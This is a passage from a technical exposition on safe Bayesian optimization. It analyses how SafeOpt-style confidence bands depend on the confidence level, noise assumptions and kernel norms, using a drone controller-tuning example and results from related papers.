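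SafeOpt chooses each setting based on earlier results, which can bias ordinary averages. Suppose a gain has a true score of 1.15, and the engineer flies it once and repeats the flight only if the first score is below 1.15. A high first score is kept as it is, but a low one is averaged with a second score, so the final average is too high by 0.02 in expectation, a fifth of the noise's standard deviation.

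The summed noise has no such bias. Its expected value is still zero, because the decision to fly again depends on the first flight's noise but gives no information about the second's. The proof needs only this property, so the gambler's stake g(x_t) may depend on all previous outcomes through x_t, as long as it is fixed before the noise n_t arrives. Chowdhury and Gopalan therefore require x_t to depend only on the past, and the noise to be sub-Gaussian given that past and x_t.

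The condition is easy to violate without noticing. If the engineer deletes flights whose scores look implausible, she is choosing which data to keep after seeing the noisy results. If she checks the weather and saves the aggressive gains for calm mornings, her choice carries information about the coming noise. If she refits the kernel or λ to the scores during the run, the weights on earlier noise terms come to depend on that noise, and the proof no longer applies.

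So adaptive choice preserves the guarantee but widens the band. For settings fixed in advance, known bounds grow only logarithmically with the number of measurements, under suitable conditions on the kernel. The bound for adaptive settings contains √γ_t, which for some kernels grows as a power of t. Researchers had asked since 2021 whether this factor was a weakness of the proofs. *Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression* (Hu and Simchi-Levi, 2026) proved that, in general, it cannot be removed.

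They constructed a kernel on a two-dimensional set of settings and a sampling rule that makes the errors in an estimated slope add up. The rule fixes one coordinate of each setting beforehand and computes the other from the noise in earlier measurements. At a single point chosen before the experiment, the error then reaches a constant fraction of the known bound with probability at least 6/11. Because this result concerns one point and one sample size, the large error comes from choosing settings adaptively, not from the number of steps or settings.

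The result is a worst case over kernels and sampling rules. Hu and Simchi-Levi leave the question open for the Matérn and squared-exponential kernels, which most applications use. SafeOpt's sampling rule is also not designed to mislead its model, so a proof tailored to that rule might allow a narrower band. There is less to gain for the drone, because γ_t grows no faster than about (ln t)² with a squared-exponential kernel and one input.

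### From a correct band to a safe run

The rest of the proof uses no probability. It covers only the runs in which the band is correct everywhere, which make up at least a fraction 1 − δ of all runs.

Experiment 1 uses a seed setting, which is safe by assumption. After each experiment, the three inequalities given earlier show that every newly certified setting is safe, so the next experiment is safe too. By induction, all experiments in the run are safe.

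This argument does not depend on how an algorithm chooses among certified settings, so other algorithms can reuse it. *Benefits of Monotonicity in Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (Losalka and Scarlett, 2023) studies problems where increasing one input, such as the torque applied to a pendulum, always raises the measured quantity, and safety means keeping that quantity below a threshold. Its algorithm raises the input to the largest value whose upper confidence limit does not exceed the threshold. The algorithm needs no Lipschitz constant, but its proofs start from the same guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the band holds for all inputs and all t.

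### Ville's inequality in safe control

In SafeOpt the gambler's capital appears only in the proof, but some control systems calculate it while they run. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2026) applies this to a robot that avoids obstacles using an imperfect model. The controller adds a margin to allow for the model's errors. A large margin is safe but slows the robot down, so the computer tests whether a smaller one would be enough.

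The test is a bet against the hypothesis that, at every step, the model's error has at least a 10% probability of exceeding the smaller margin. The capital starts at 1 and is multiplied by 1.05 at each step where the error stays within the margin, and by 0.55 at each step where it doesn't. If the hypothesis is true, the capital does not grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. A capital of 20 therefore counts as evidence that the margin is good enough. Reaching it takes 62 steps if the error never exceeds the margin, or 75 if it does so once. Statisticians call this kind of running capital an e-process.

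Trakas and colleagues state explicitly that such a certificate means the risk was below 10% at some moment before the certificate was issued. It does not identify that moment or guarantee that the risk is still low. In an example with simulated share prices, a margin received its certificate on day 725 of trading, when its risk was below the 5% limit, but the risk later rose above the limit again.

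Using a certificate for future steps requires assuming a known bound on how much the risk can increase as the robot's position, control input and disturbances change. If the possible increase under this bound uses up the allowance, the controller returns to the large margin. Under this assumption, with probability at least 1 − δ, the risk of the next step stays below a chosen level α₀ throughout the run.

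That guarantee limits the risk at each step, but the risks can still add up to a likely failure. Trakas and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the probability of leaving the safe region at any time. With α₀ = 30% and δ = 20%, one of the combinations they simulated, this bound reaches 100% within five steps of the earliest time the controller could leave the large margin. SafeOpt needs no comparable assumption about drifting risk because its f never changes, so what has been learned from the data about a setting remains true for the next experiment.

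*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses Ville's inequality on two levels. A barrier certificate is a non-negative function of the system's state that is at least 1 everywhere outside the safe region and never rises on average as the system moves. It is therefore a supermartingale, so if it starts at 0.02, the system has at most a 2% chance of ever leaving the safe region.

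A certificate learned from data may rise on average on the real system, which would make it invalid. Cao and colleagues therefore run a second supermartingale, which tracks the capital from betting that the certificate will rise, and raise an alarm when the capital reaches 1/α. If the certificate is valid, Ville's inequality limits the probability of a false alarm during an episode to α. An alarm is evidence that the certificate no longer fits the system, but Cao and colleagues stress that it does not predict that the system is about to become unsafe. The absence of an alarm does not prove that the certificate is valid, because the inequality limits only false alarms. The system can leave the safe region before the capital has grown enough to raise an alarm.

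## How the guarantee depends on the confidence level

A smaller δ gives a stronger guarantee and a wider band. In the determinant formula for the width multiplier,

β_t = B + (R/√λ)·√( ln det(I + K_t/λ) + 2·ln(1/δ) ),

δ appears inside a logarithm, which is itself under a square root, so the band widens slowly. Suppose that R = √λ and that the logarithm of the determinant has reached 20. Lowering δ from 10% to 0.1% then raises the noise term from 4.96 to 5.82, or by 17%. With B = 2, the whole multiplier rises by only 12%.

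For the drone, after its first flight with a score of 1.2 at a gain of 1.0, the effect is as follows:

| δ | Multiplier | Lower limit at the seed | Certified gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.45 | 0.75 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| 5% | 5.26 | 0.67 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| 1% | 5.72 | 0.62 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| 0.1% | 6.29 | 0.56 | 0.9 to 1.1 |
| One in a million | 7.68 | 0.42 | 0.9 to 1.1 |
| One in a billion | 8.79 | 0.31 | 0.9 to 1.1 |

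When the allowed probability of a safety failure is lowered from one half to one in a billion, the number of controller gains the engineer can treat as safe falls from five to three. Two more flights at the seed gain with the same score would bring the number back to five.

Most of the width has nothing to do with δ. At δ = 100%, which guarantees nothing, the multiplier would still be 4.15. This suggests that the band fails much less often than δ allows, and simulations agree. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, used a close relative of this formula on 50 random functions, with 10,000 simulated data sets of 50 measurements for each. The multiplier averaged 4.20 at δ = 10% and 4.88 at δ = 0.01%, so a thousandfold smaller δ cost 16% in width. The band contained the whole function every time, even at δ = 10%, where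 1,000 misses per function would have been acceptable. (They checked the band only after the fiftieth measurement, which is an easier test than checking it at every step.)

*Regret-Based (ε,δ)-optimal Stopping Criteria for Bayesian Optimization* (2026) reports a similar insensitivity to δ in ordinary optimization without safety constraints, for a rule that decides when the best setting so far is good enough to stop. Changing δ by a factor of 20 moved the rule's success rate by at most two percentage points on some test problems and raised it on others.

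### Information gain

The other term under the root, ln det(I + K_t/λ), is twice the information gain of the run. Srinivas and colleagues define the information gain as

H(y) − H(y | f),

where H(y) is the entropy of the measured outcomes, a measure of how unpredictable they are, and H(y | f) is the entropy left once f is known, which comes from the noise alone. The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

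A single drone flight yields 2.31 nats of information at any gain. Two flights at the same gain yield 2.65 nats together, because the second mostly repeats the information from the first. Flights at gains of 1.0 and 1.1 yield 2.99 nats. Flights at 0.5 and 3.0, the two ends of the range, yield 4.62 nats. No other pair yields more, so the maximum information gain from two flights, γ_2, is 4.62 nats.

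Formulas that contain γ_t give a wider band than necessary, because γ_2 includes a flight at 3.0, which SafeOpt should never make. γ_t is also hard to compute. Srinivas and colleagues note that finding the t settings that give the most information is NP-hard, but that picking the most uncertain setting each time gives at least 63% of the maximum. An engineer who uses this shortcut has to divide the result by 0.63, or her band may be too narrow. *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits* (2020) describes a proper bound on γ_t as challenging to find, and the usual performance guarantees as incomplete without one. However, *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* notes that the safety guarantee still holds if γ_t is replaced by the information the run has actually gained, which a computer can calculate exactly.

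Making δ ten times smaller adds 4.61 to the sum under the root. Flying the drone once at a gain about which the model has no information adds 4.62. The two changes therefore raise the multiplier by about the same amount, though the flight also provides new information.

### SafeOpt's original width

Sui and colleagues proved their theorem with the much larger multiplier

√( 2B² + 300·γ_t·ln³(t/δ) ).

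In the paper, B limits the squared norm, so the formula there contains 2B. With γ_t = 10 (the same amount of information as a log determinant of 20), t = 100 and δ = 5%, the cubed logarithm is 439, the second term is about 1.3 million, and the band extends about 1,150 standard deviations each way. The determinant formula gives B + 5.1 standard deviations.

At that width, the engineer would have to fly the seed gain more than 9,000 times before the data put its lower limit above zero, even if the multiplier stopped growing. Sui and colleagues warn that overly conservative bounds slow the algorithm considerably.

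Lowering δ also raises the multiplier much more in this formula, because δ is inside a cubed logarithm that multiplies the information gain. Going from 10% to 0.1% raises the multiplier from 994 to 2,140, an increase of 115% instead of 17%.

### Slower learning

With a wider band, the search certifies fewer settings at each step, so it takes longer. After n flights at one gain, the model's standard deviation there is about 0.1/√n. If the multiplier doubles, it therefore takes four times as many flights to bring the band back to the same width.

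The same square appears in SafeOpt's theorem. The recommended setting is within ε of the best reachable one from step t* on, where t* is the first step that satisfies

t* / (β²·γ) ≥ 8·(N + 1) / ( ε²·ln(1 + 1/λ) ).

Here β is the multiplier and γ is the maximum information gain, both at step t*, and N is the number of settings that could be certified from the seed if f were known exactly. With B = 2 and β and γ at the values used above, lowering δ from 10% to 0.1% increases t* by 26% under the determinant formula and makes it 4.6 times as large under the original formula.

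These ratios are more useful than t* itself. For the drone, with N = 19, ε = 0.1, γ = 10 and a multiplier of 7.1, the condition requires about 1.7 million flights to choose among 26 gains.

With a limited budget, a run can end before it has certified anything beyond the seed set. In their 2024 simulations, Fiedler and colleagues ran SafeOpt with a proved multiplier 10,000 times on each of 100 functions, with 20 experiments per run. They kept δ at 1% and varied B. With the correct value, B = 10, 30% of the runs certified nothing beyond the seed set. Raising B to 20, which widens the confidence intervals, increased that share to 68% and lowered the average final result from 82% to 77% of the way from the threshold to the optimum. No run made an unsafe choice with either value.

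With a log determinant of 20 and R = √λ, δ would have to fall from 1% to about 10^−47 to widen the band as much as the larger B did.

### Several limits and several runs

Many applications have more than one safety limit, and a run fails if it breaks any of them. The simplest solution is to give each of m limits its own band with failure probability δ/m. By the union bound, all the bands are then correct with probability at least 1 − δ. For δ = 5% and a log determinant of 20 for each limit, going from one limit to five raises the noise term from 5.10 to 5.40. Even with a limit on each of the 224 monitored signals of the Swiss proton accelerator, it would rise only to 6.07.

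*Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* instead treats performance and all the safety measures as one function, with an extra input that identifies the quantity, and proves a single confidence band for that function. One δ then covers all the quantities, but the information gain includes the measurements of every one. If five quantities are unrelated and each has a log determinant of 20, the total is 100 and the noise term is 10.3, almost twice what splitting δ would give. The single band is more attractive when the quantities are closely related, because measuring one then also narrows the band for the others.

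Some guarantees have two separate failure probabilities. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) proves safety and near-optimality "with probability at least 1 − ν and confidence at least 1 − κ". The total failure probability is at most ν + κ, so if ν is 1%, reducing κ from one in a thousand to one in a million barely lowers this bound. In that theorem, δ is the accuracy of the final answer rather than a failure probability.

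The guarantee covers only one run. Risks add up over runs as they do over steps, so a hundred runs at δ = 5% allow up to five failures on average. To keep the total risk over all hundred at 5%, the engineer would need δ = 0.05% for each, which widens the noise term by 16%. Restarts also count as new runs. If she abandons a run, changes the kernel and begins again, the probability that at least one of the two runs fails can be as high as 2δ.

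Tuning one machine for several conditions raises the same problem. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* considers a quadrotor that needs different gains at different speeds. If each speed were tuned in a separate run, each run would be safe with probability 1 − δ, but the risk of a failure in at least one run could be higher, reaching up to 50% for ten speeds with δ = 5%. The paper therefore computes the information gain over settings and speeds together, so that safety holds for all speeds jointly with probability 1 − δ.

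### What a small δ leaves out

All these probabilities are guaranteed only if the kernel, B and R are right. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe also tested a wrong kernel, meant for smoother functions than the ones they had generated. At δ = 10%, 2 of 50 functions left the band more often than δ allows. At δ = 0.01%, 13 did. The band was 20% wider at δ = 0.01%, so it failed less often, but the allowed failure rate was a thousand times lower.

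An engineer who can accept a wider band should therefore decide whether to raise B or lower δ. With a log determinant of 20 and R = √λ, the multiplier for B = 2 and δ = 0.02% is about the same as for B = 3 and δ = 5%. If she thinks there is a 5% chance that the drone's norm exceeds 2, lowering δ cannot bring her total risk reliably below 5%, but raising B might.

A failure probability also counts all violations equally. On their electric motor, Wang and colleagues recorded 39 threshold violations in five runs of 100 trials each. Most were responses that were too slow or overshot too much, and a few were steady-state errors. None broke the limit on signal energy, which protects the hardware from excessive current. If one δ covers all three limits, a slow response counts the same as a current that could damage the motor. The engineer could instead divide a 5% failure probability unequally,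 with 0.1% for the current limit and 4.9% for the other two.

### How many clean runs it takes

Suppose a method is claimed to have a failure probability below 1%. If the true figure were 1%, the chance of 299 independent clean runs in a row would be 0.99^299, or 4.95%. It therefore takes about 300 independent clean runs to support the claim with 95% confidence.

| Clean runs, no failures | Upper limit on the failure probability (95% confidence) |
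|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

If one run fails, the claim of 1% needs 473 runs instead of 299.

What counts is the number of runs. A single clean run leaves the upper limit at 95%, whether it has 20 experiments or 200.

Testing δ on the drone itself would take 299 runs of perhaps 30 flights each, or nearly 9,000 flights. Before each new run, the engineer would have to discard everything she had learned, though she would know which gains were safe long before the last run. She would also have to recognise violations from noisy scores.

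Failures can be counted in simulation. Fiedler and colleagues saw none in 10,000 runs on one function, with the correct B and δ = 1%. The failure probability for that function is therefore below 0.03%, with 95% confidence. Wang and colleagues ran their method 100 times on each of three test functions without a violation. This supports a failure probability below 3% for each function, and below 1% on average over the three.

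The guarantee is supposed to hold for each function separately, so an average over functions can hide a serious problem. When Fiedler and colleagues set B to 2.5 instead of 10, only 0.86% of all runs had a violation, which looks consistent with δ = 1%. But on the worst of the 100 functions, 1,338 of 10,000 runs had a violation. A test that used a new random function for every run would probably have missed this.

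The results also depend on how the programmer generates the test functions. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe found their violations with functions built from random combinations of special basis functions. When they repeated the wrong-kernel test with the more usual sums of kernel bumps, no function exceeded δ. A simulation in which the kernel and B are right by construction can expose a programming error or a loose formula, but it cannot show that the kernel and B are right for a real drone.

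### Choosing δ

One way to choose δ is to compare the cost of a failed run with the cost of extra experiments. Suppose that the drone needs 30 flights at δ = 5%, that the number of flights grows with the square of the multiplier, and that a failed run costs as much as 1,000 flights. With B = 2, R = √λ and a log determinant of 20, the costs, measured in flights, are:

| δ | Flights needed | Expected cost of failure | Total |
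|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.9 | 100 | 128.9 |
| 5% | 30.0 | 50 | 80.0 |
| 1% | 32.7 | 10 | 42.7 |
| 0.1% | 36.4 | 1 | 37.4 |
| 0.01% | 40.0 | 0.1 | 40.1 |

The best δ is a little above 0.1%. If avoiding a failure were worth a million flights, the best δ would be about 1.5 in a million, and the run would take about 47 flights. The best δ is roughly inversely proportional to the harm from a failure, because each further reduction in δ adds only a few flights.

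The calculation is crude because it treats δ as the actual failure probability, which is often much lower when the assumptions hold and can be much higher when they don't. Even so, it makes the usual δ of 5% or 1% hard to defend for a machine that a single failure would destroy.

Published papers seldom derive δ from the harm at stake. Chowdhury and Gopalan call it a "free" parameter, and Sui and colleagues give no value for their experiments, including the one with data from injured rats. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler and colleagues use 1%, in simulations where a failure harms nobody. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* treats the multiplier itself as the setting that controls the confidence level. But a multiplier need not correspond to any δ. For example, the popular choice of 2 leaves no room for noise when B = 2.

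Wang and colleagues come closest to practical advice. When trials are cheap and cause little wear, they recommend a wide band and conservative thresholds. When trials are expensive but the hardware has its own protection, they would relax the performance thresholds and keep the physical limits strict. For drones, which an unsafe controller can crash, they advise against relying on the optimizer alone for protection.

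## How the guarantee depends on the noise model

Only one of the two terms in the width multiplier comes from noise. In

β_t = B + (R/√λ)·√( ln det(I + K_t/λ) + 2·ln(1/δ) ),

The formula for β_t holds when the noise is sub-Gaussian with assumed scale R and has mean zero given the past. Setting R to zero still leaves β_t = B. A stronger assumption about the noise can give a narrower band, or even one that is certain to be correct, but the assumption is also more likely to be false.

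### Exact measurements

Suppose that the drone's score has no noise. The first flight, at a gain of 1.0, then returns exactly 1.15. Many functions with a norm of at most 2 pass through that point, and they disagree everywhere else. Lahr, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal kernel regression bounds under energy-bounded noise*, recall the classical limit for this case:

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ √(B² − ‖μ‖²)·σ(x),

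where μ is the function of smallest norm through the data and σ is the model's standard deviation with λ = 0. The function μ uses up part of the allowed norm, and f may spend the rest on bumps away from the tested settings.

For the drone, ‖μ‖ is 1.15 and the square root is 1.64. The score at a gain of 1.4 is then at least 0.12, but the score at 2.4 could be anywhere between −1.46 and 1.78. Suppose a setting counts as safe when its own lower limit is above zero. Then the gains from 0.6 to 1.4 count as safe after this one flight, but only those from 0.9 to 1.1 do after the noisy flight that scored 1.2.

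This formula has no δ because nothing is random. The limit can fail only if the kernel or B is wrong. Repeating a flight is pointless because it returns the same number.

### Why bounded noise can give certainty

If the noise never exceeds a known limit E in either direction, then f(x) must be between y − E and y + E when the score is y. The true function satisfies all these limits and has a norm of at most B, so its value at any setting is at least the lowest value that any such function takes there. A method that uses this lower limit to certify settings has a failure probability of zero, as long as E and B are right. A Lipschitz constant can replace B, as in the method of Fiedler and colleagues that the next section covers. They also point out that the noise limits may differ upwards and downwards, and from one setting or experiment to the next.

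If E = 0.2 for the drone, a first score of 1.2 means that the underlying score at the seed is at least 1.0. With L = 3, this certifies the gains from 0.7 to 1.3. If the noise also has mean zero, it is sub-Gaussian with R = 0.2, so the engineer could use the multiplier above instead. The lower limit at the seed would then be 0.34, which certifies only the gains from 0.9 to 1.1 and still leaves a 5% chance of failure.

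The advantage disappears as data accumulate. The certain band has to allow for noise that is +0.2 in every flight, so averaging doesn't help. The probabilistic band rules this out by assuming a mean of zero. For one gain flown repeatedly, with the mixed-stakes limit from before and δ = 5%, the two compare as follows:

| Flights at one gain | Certain, in the worst case | Correct at all steps with probability 95% |
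|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±0.20 | ±0.73 |
| 10 | ±0.20 | ±0.19 |
| 100 | ±0.20 | ±0.066 |
| 1,000 | ±0.20 | ±0.023 |

Lahr and colleagues saw the same pattern when they limited the total energy of the noise (the sum of its squares). On random functions with up to 1,000 measurements, their band, which holds with certainty, was at first much narrower than a standard 99% band. It then stopped improving while the standard band kept shrinking. *Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise* (2026) extends bands of this kind to more complex descriptions of the noise.

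Sui and colleagues assume bounded noise in their safety theorem but guarantee safety only with high probability, because their band relies on averaging. But the noise in their model is normal, which is unbounded, so strictly speaking the theorem does not cover it.

### Normal and sub-Gaussian noise

For a fixed f, assuming normal rather than sub-Gaussian noise barely strengthens the guarantee, because Ville's inequality gives the same bound in both cases. Normality matters when the guarantee is read as an average over random draws of f.

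Stenger and colleagues list sub-Gaussian noise among SafeOpt's standard assumptions. This assumption is fairly permissive because the noise may have a different distribution in every flight, and its size may depend on earlier results, provided that its mean stays zero and its tails stay within the sub-Gaussian bound set by R.

The engineer still has to supply R. Fiedler and colleagues consider it standard, and in many cases harmless, to assume a known upper limit on R, and Avery and colleagues note that earlier work on safe optimization with noisy constraints assumes that the amount of noise is known. But R can be much larger than the standard deviation of the noise. Suppose that the drone's score is exact in 99% of flights, and that in the other 1% a gust adds or subtracts 1. The standard deviation is 0.1, but the smallest valid R is about 0.31. If the engineer flies 30 times at the seed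 to measure the noise, she has a 74% chance of meeting no gust and concluding that there is no noise.

### When R is wrong

If R is too high, the guarantee still holds but the search slows down. With R = 0.2 instead of 0.1, the drone's first flight certifies three gains instead of five. With R = 0.5, the lower limit at the seed is −0.63, and the flight certifies no new gains.

If R is too low, the guarantee weakens quickly. Let R' be the true scale and D the largest value that the log determinant reaches during the run. The band then carries a proved failure probability of δ', where

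2·ln(1/δ') = (R/R')²·( D + 2·ln(1/δ) ) − D.

For δ = 5%, this gives:

| R' exceeds R by | Proved limit on failure, D = 4.6 (one flight) | Proved limit on failure, D = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 5% |
| 5% | 8% | 17% |
| 10% | 13% | 48% |
| 20% | 25% | none |
| 50% | 95% | none |

Over a long run of experiments, a 14% error in R is enough to invalidate the proof. The actual failure rate may stay far below these limits, because the band is usually wider than it needs to be. Even so, an engineer whose guess of R may be off by 20% would gain more from a better estimate of R than from lowering δ from 5% to 1%.

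### Noise that varies with the setting

An aggressive gain may make the drone's score noisier than a gentle one does. Using the largest noise scale of all settings as R keeps the guarantee but gives the less noisy measurements too little weight. *Information Directed Sampling and Bandits with Heteroscedastic Noise* (Kirschner and Krause, 2018) addresses this when the scale ρ(x) is known at every setting, by dividing each measurement by the ρ(x) for its setting. The noise then has a constant scale of 1, so the older proof applies unchanged. The resulting band holds at all steps with probability at least 1 − δ.

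The estimate gives less weight to noisier results. If the noise scale is 0.1 at one gain and 0.3 at another, one flight at the first gain counts as much as nine at the second. In tests without a safety limit, where each option's noise scale was between 0.1 and 1, algorithms that used the individual scales did better than those that assumed a scale of 1 for every option.

It is hard to know ρ(x) everywhere before a safe run, because the engineer can't measure the noise at gains she isn't allowed to fly. Makarova and colleagues estimate ρ(x) from repeated trials, but too low an estimate carries the same danger as too low an R.

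### Heavy tails

Some noise is not sub-Gaussian for any R, because extreme values are too common. Delays in data networks and price changes in finance are standard examples. Chowdhury and Gopalan (2019), in *Bayesian Optimization under Heavy-tailed Payoffs*, expect the usual band to be incorrect under such noise. They replace outcomes beyond a cut-off with zero, and the cut-off rises slowly with the number of experiments. This rule is fixed in advance, unlike deleting implausible scores by eye, and the band is wider to allow for the bias that the replacement causes.

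The resulting band is much wider. The method needs a limit on the average squared outcome, which is about 4 for the drone because its score can be as large as 2. In the noise term of the multiplier, three times the cut-off replaces R. Even with λ = 1, the engineer would need nearly half a million flights at one gain to bring the band within ±1 of the estimate. Chowdhury and Gopalan's algorithm has no safety limit. They wanted good average performance over a long run, and a band this wide can be adequate for that.

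Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues (2026), in *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise*, derive a separate band for each of several kinds of noise. The estimate at a setting is a weighted sum of the outcomes, so its noise error is the same weighted sum of the noise terms. They bound this sum directly at every setting and step, allowing a failure risk of 6δ/(π²t²) at step t so that the total risk is at most δ. An upper limit on the noise parameters is enough, as with R.

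The multiplier on the noise gets larger as the engineer assumes less about the noise's tails. For the drone's 26 gains at flight 30, with δ = 5%, the multiplier is 5.5 if the noise is sub-Gaussian and about 1,240 if only the variance is known. In the second case, it grows with 1/√δ, so a failure probability ten times smaller makes the noise part about three times as wide. The previous section's finding that higher confidence widens the bounds very little therefore depends on thin tails.

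Sub-exponential noise falls between these two. Its tails are heavier than those of a normal distribution but still fall exponentially. Teutsch and colleagues tested this case with a simulated controller that may act only if it can certify its action as safe. After 1,000 measurements, the controller found a certified action in 71.6% of the test states with the band for sub-exponential noise, but it never found one with the variance-only band or Chowdhury and Gopalan's band.

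For sub-Gaussian noise, the new band is also narrower than the determinant formula's in many cases. After the drone's first flight, the new band at a gain of 1.2 is ±0.94, compared with ±1.54 for the determinant formula. Teutsch and colleagues name safe Bayesian optimization as an application, but they treat the settings as fixed in advance. Once the second gain depends on the first score, the weights in the sum depend on the noise, and the proof no longer applies.

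A union bound can cover every possible sequence of gains if the noise is independent of the gains. With 29 free choices among 26 gains, this raises the sub-Gaussian multiplier at flight 30 from 5.5 to 14.8, which removes most of the benefit.

### Biased and correlated noise

A bias does more harm as data accumulate. Suppose a misaligned camera adds 0.3 to every score. After four flights at the same gain, the band for R = 0.1 is ±0.27, and on average it excludes the true score. After ten flights at a gain of 2.3, where the true score is 0.18, the lower limit averages just over 0.30, which is enough to certify the unsafe gain 2.4. Lahr and colleagues warn that shrinking bands may mislead in this way unless the noise is independent and has mean zero.

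Correlation can have the same effect without any long-term bias. In the earlier example, gusts contributed 0.08 to the standard deviation of the score and the sensor 0.06. If the wind is the same in all flights on one day, the average of 100 flights has a standard deviation of 0.080, whereas independent noise would give 0.010. The noise also no longer has mean zero given the past, because high scores in the morning make high scores in the afternoon more likely.

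Teutsch and colleagues can allow for correlation between flights if the engineer knows an upper limit on the covariance, but their method is still restricted to fixed settings. The bands that hold with certainty don't require this knowledge, because a limit on the size or energy of the noise also covers bias and correlation. The method of Lahr and colleagues has this generality, but it cannot use two measurements at the same setting. Spreading the flights over many days is often the simplest remedy for correlation.

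### Simulating the noise

In *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, Tokmak, Schön and Baumann replace the separate proofs for each kind of noise with a simulation. The user supplies a program that draws random noise values, and the distribution may have heavy tails or depend on the setting. For each experiment t, with one measured function, the method works as follows:

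1. It computes κ_t = 6κ/(π²t²), the share of the simulation risk κ for this step.
2. It finds the smallest number of draws m_t for which (1 − ν)^m_t ≤ κ_t.
3. It draws m_t noise values and takes the largest absolute value as the bound b_t.

Real noise can exceed b_t with a probability above ν only if all m_t draws missed the most extreme part of the distribution, which happens with probability at most κ_t. With ν = 0.1 and κ = 0.001, the method needs 71 draws for the first experiment, 128 for the 20th and 171 for the 200th.

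The bounds then go into the band. The noise error at any setting is at most σ_t(x)·√(Q_t/λ), and Q_t is at most q_t·(n_1² + … + n_t²), where q_t is the largest eigenvalue of K_t(K_t + λI)⁻¹ and always less than 1. Replacing each noise term with its bound gives

β_t = B + √(q_t/λ)·√( b_1² + … + b_t² ).

If all the bounds hold, this band is correct with certainty, even if the noise is biased or correlated. But like other certain bands, it does not keep narrowing with repeated tests. The multiplier grows like √t, while the standard deviation at a repeatedly tested setting shrinks like 1/√t, so the noise part of the band there stays about as wide as a typical b_t. For the drone with normal noise, it never gets much below ±0.3, while the determinant formula reaches ±0.06 after 100 flights. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann acknowledge having no proof that their search finishes in finite time. They suggest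 that growth of order √t would be enough, but at that rate the band stops narrowing.

The user also has to know much more about the noise than R. For noise known only to be sub-Gaussian, the paper suggests simulating normal noise with standard deviation R, described as having the heaviest tails allowed. Other sub-Gaussian noise can have heavier tails at some thresholds. For example, noise that is zero in 85% of experiments and ±2R in the rest is sub-Gaussian with scale R, but it reaches a magnitude of 2R about three times as often as normal noise does.

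### What the experiments tested

All the experiments used ν = 0.1 and κ = 0.001. In the first, the noise was uniform between −0.001 and 0.001. The new method found the maximum safely and did about as well as the standard method with R = 0.001.

In the second, the noise at setting a was |a|/5 times a Student-t variable with ten degrees of freedom, which has heavy tails. The standard method tried unsafe settings, and the new one did not. But the standard method ran with R = 10⁻⁵, while the noise at a = 1 has a standard deviation of 0.22, about 22,000 times R. With such a small R, the band makes almost no allowance for noise, so normal noise of the same size could have caused violations too. No R is strictly valid for Student-t noise, but a run with R = 0.3 would have shown whether the heavy tails matter in practice.

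The third experiment tuned two controller parameters of a simulated Franka robot arm, which had to reach a target quickly with little effort. The safety limit required the distance to the target to shrink fast enough, and the best settings were close to that limit. Starting from one safe setting, the method ran for 200 iterations without a violation. The noise model was Gaussian with a constant standard deviation of 0.01, so this run did not test the method under unusual noise.

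### Does the theorem cover the whole run?

The safety theorem claims that every experiment is safe, with a probability of 1 − ν over the real noise and a confidence of 1 − κ over the simulated draws. The proof establishes the first of these two statements and needs the second, each with confidence 1 − κ:

for every t, P( |n_t| ≤ b_t ) ≥ 1 − ν

P( |n_t| ≤ b_t for every t ) ≥ 1 − ν

The schedule κ_t makes the simulation reliable at all steps together, but the noise bound at each step can still fail with probability up to ν. With ν = 0.1 and 20 independent noise terms, all the bounds might hold in only 12% of runs. The band for experiment 20 depends on all 20 bounds, so the proof doesn't establish a per-step guarantee of 1 − ν either.

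In practice the bounds are more conservative than ν implies. A new noise value exceeds the largest of m independent draws from the same continuous distribution with probability 1/(m + 1), which is 1.4% for the first experiment. In about 74% of runs of 200 experiments, however, at least one noise value would exceed its bound.

The band can still be correct when a noise value exceeds its bound, because the band depends only on the sum of the squared noise values. With normal noise, the largest of 71 draws is typically 2.6 standard deviations, so the squared bounds add up to more than six times the squared noise on average, and one value above its bound hardly matters. The theorem may well be true for such noise, but its proof has a gap.

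In SafeOpt's lemma, the position of "for all t" didn't matter because the intervals were nested. Nesting doesn't help here because the proof covers only the separate interval of each step, even though the algorithm uses nested intervals.

Dividing ν among the steps as well as κ would close both gaps. All the noise bounds would then hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − ν, and the rest of the argument would be valid. For a run of 200 experiments with one measured function, each step would get ν = 0.0005 and κ = 0.000005, and would need about 24,400 draws instead of at most 171. A computer can generate these in an instant, but the band would be wider, because the largest of 24,400 draws is about 1.5 times the largest of 171 for normal noise and about twice as large for the Student-t noise of the second experiment.

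A second repair treats the noise of the whole run as one draw, much as Calafiore did with prediction errors. If the noise doesn't depend on the settings, the computer can simulate complete noise sequences, find the largest value of (n_1² + … + n_t²)/t at any step of any sequence, and use it to bound the sum of squares in the real run. With ν = 0.1 and κ = 0.001, 66 sequences are enough, whatever the length of the run. Either repair would give a guarantee for the whole run, but with ν = 0.1 it would still allow about one run in ten to fail.

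## When the assumptions about the function are wrong

The engineer can learn about the noise by flying the seed gain thirty times, but she learns nothing from those flights about the score at other gains. The guarantee also depends on those scores. It holds only if f has a norm of at most B under the chosen kernel and, where the algorithm uses a Lipschitz constant, a slope of at most L. If B or L is too low, δ no longer limits the share of runs that fail.

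Consider another drone, with the score

f(x) = 5.4·k(x, 1.0) − 5.4·k(x, 1.5).

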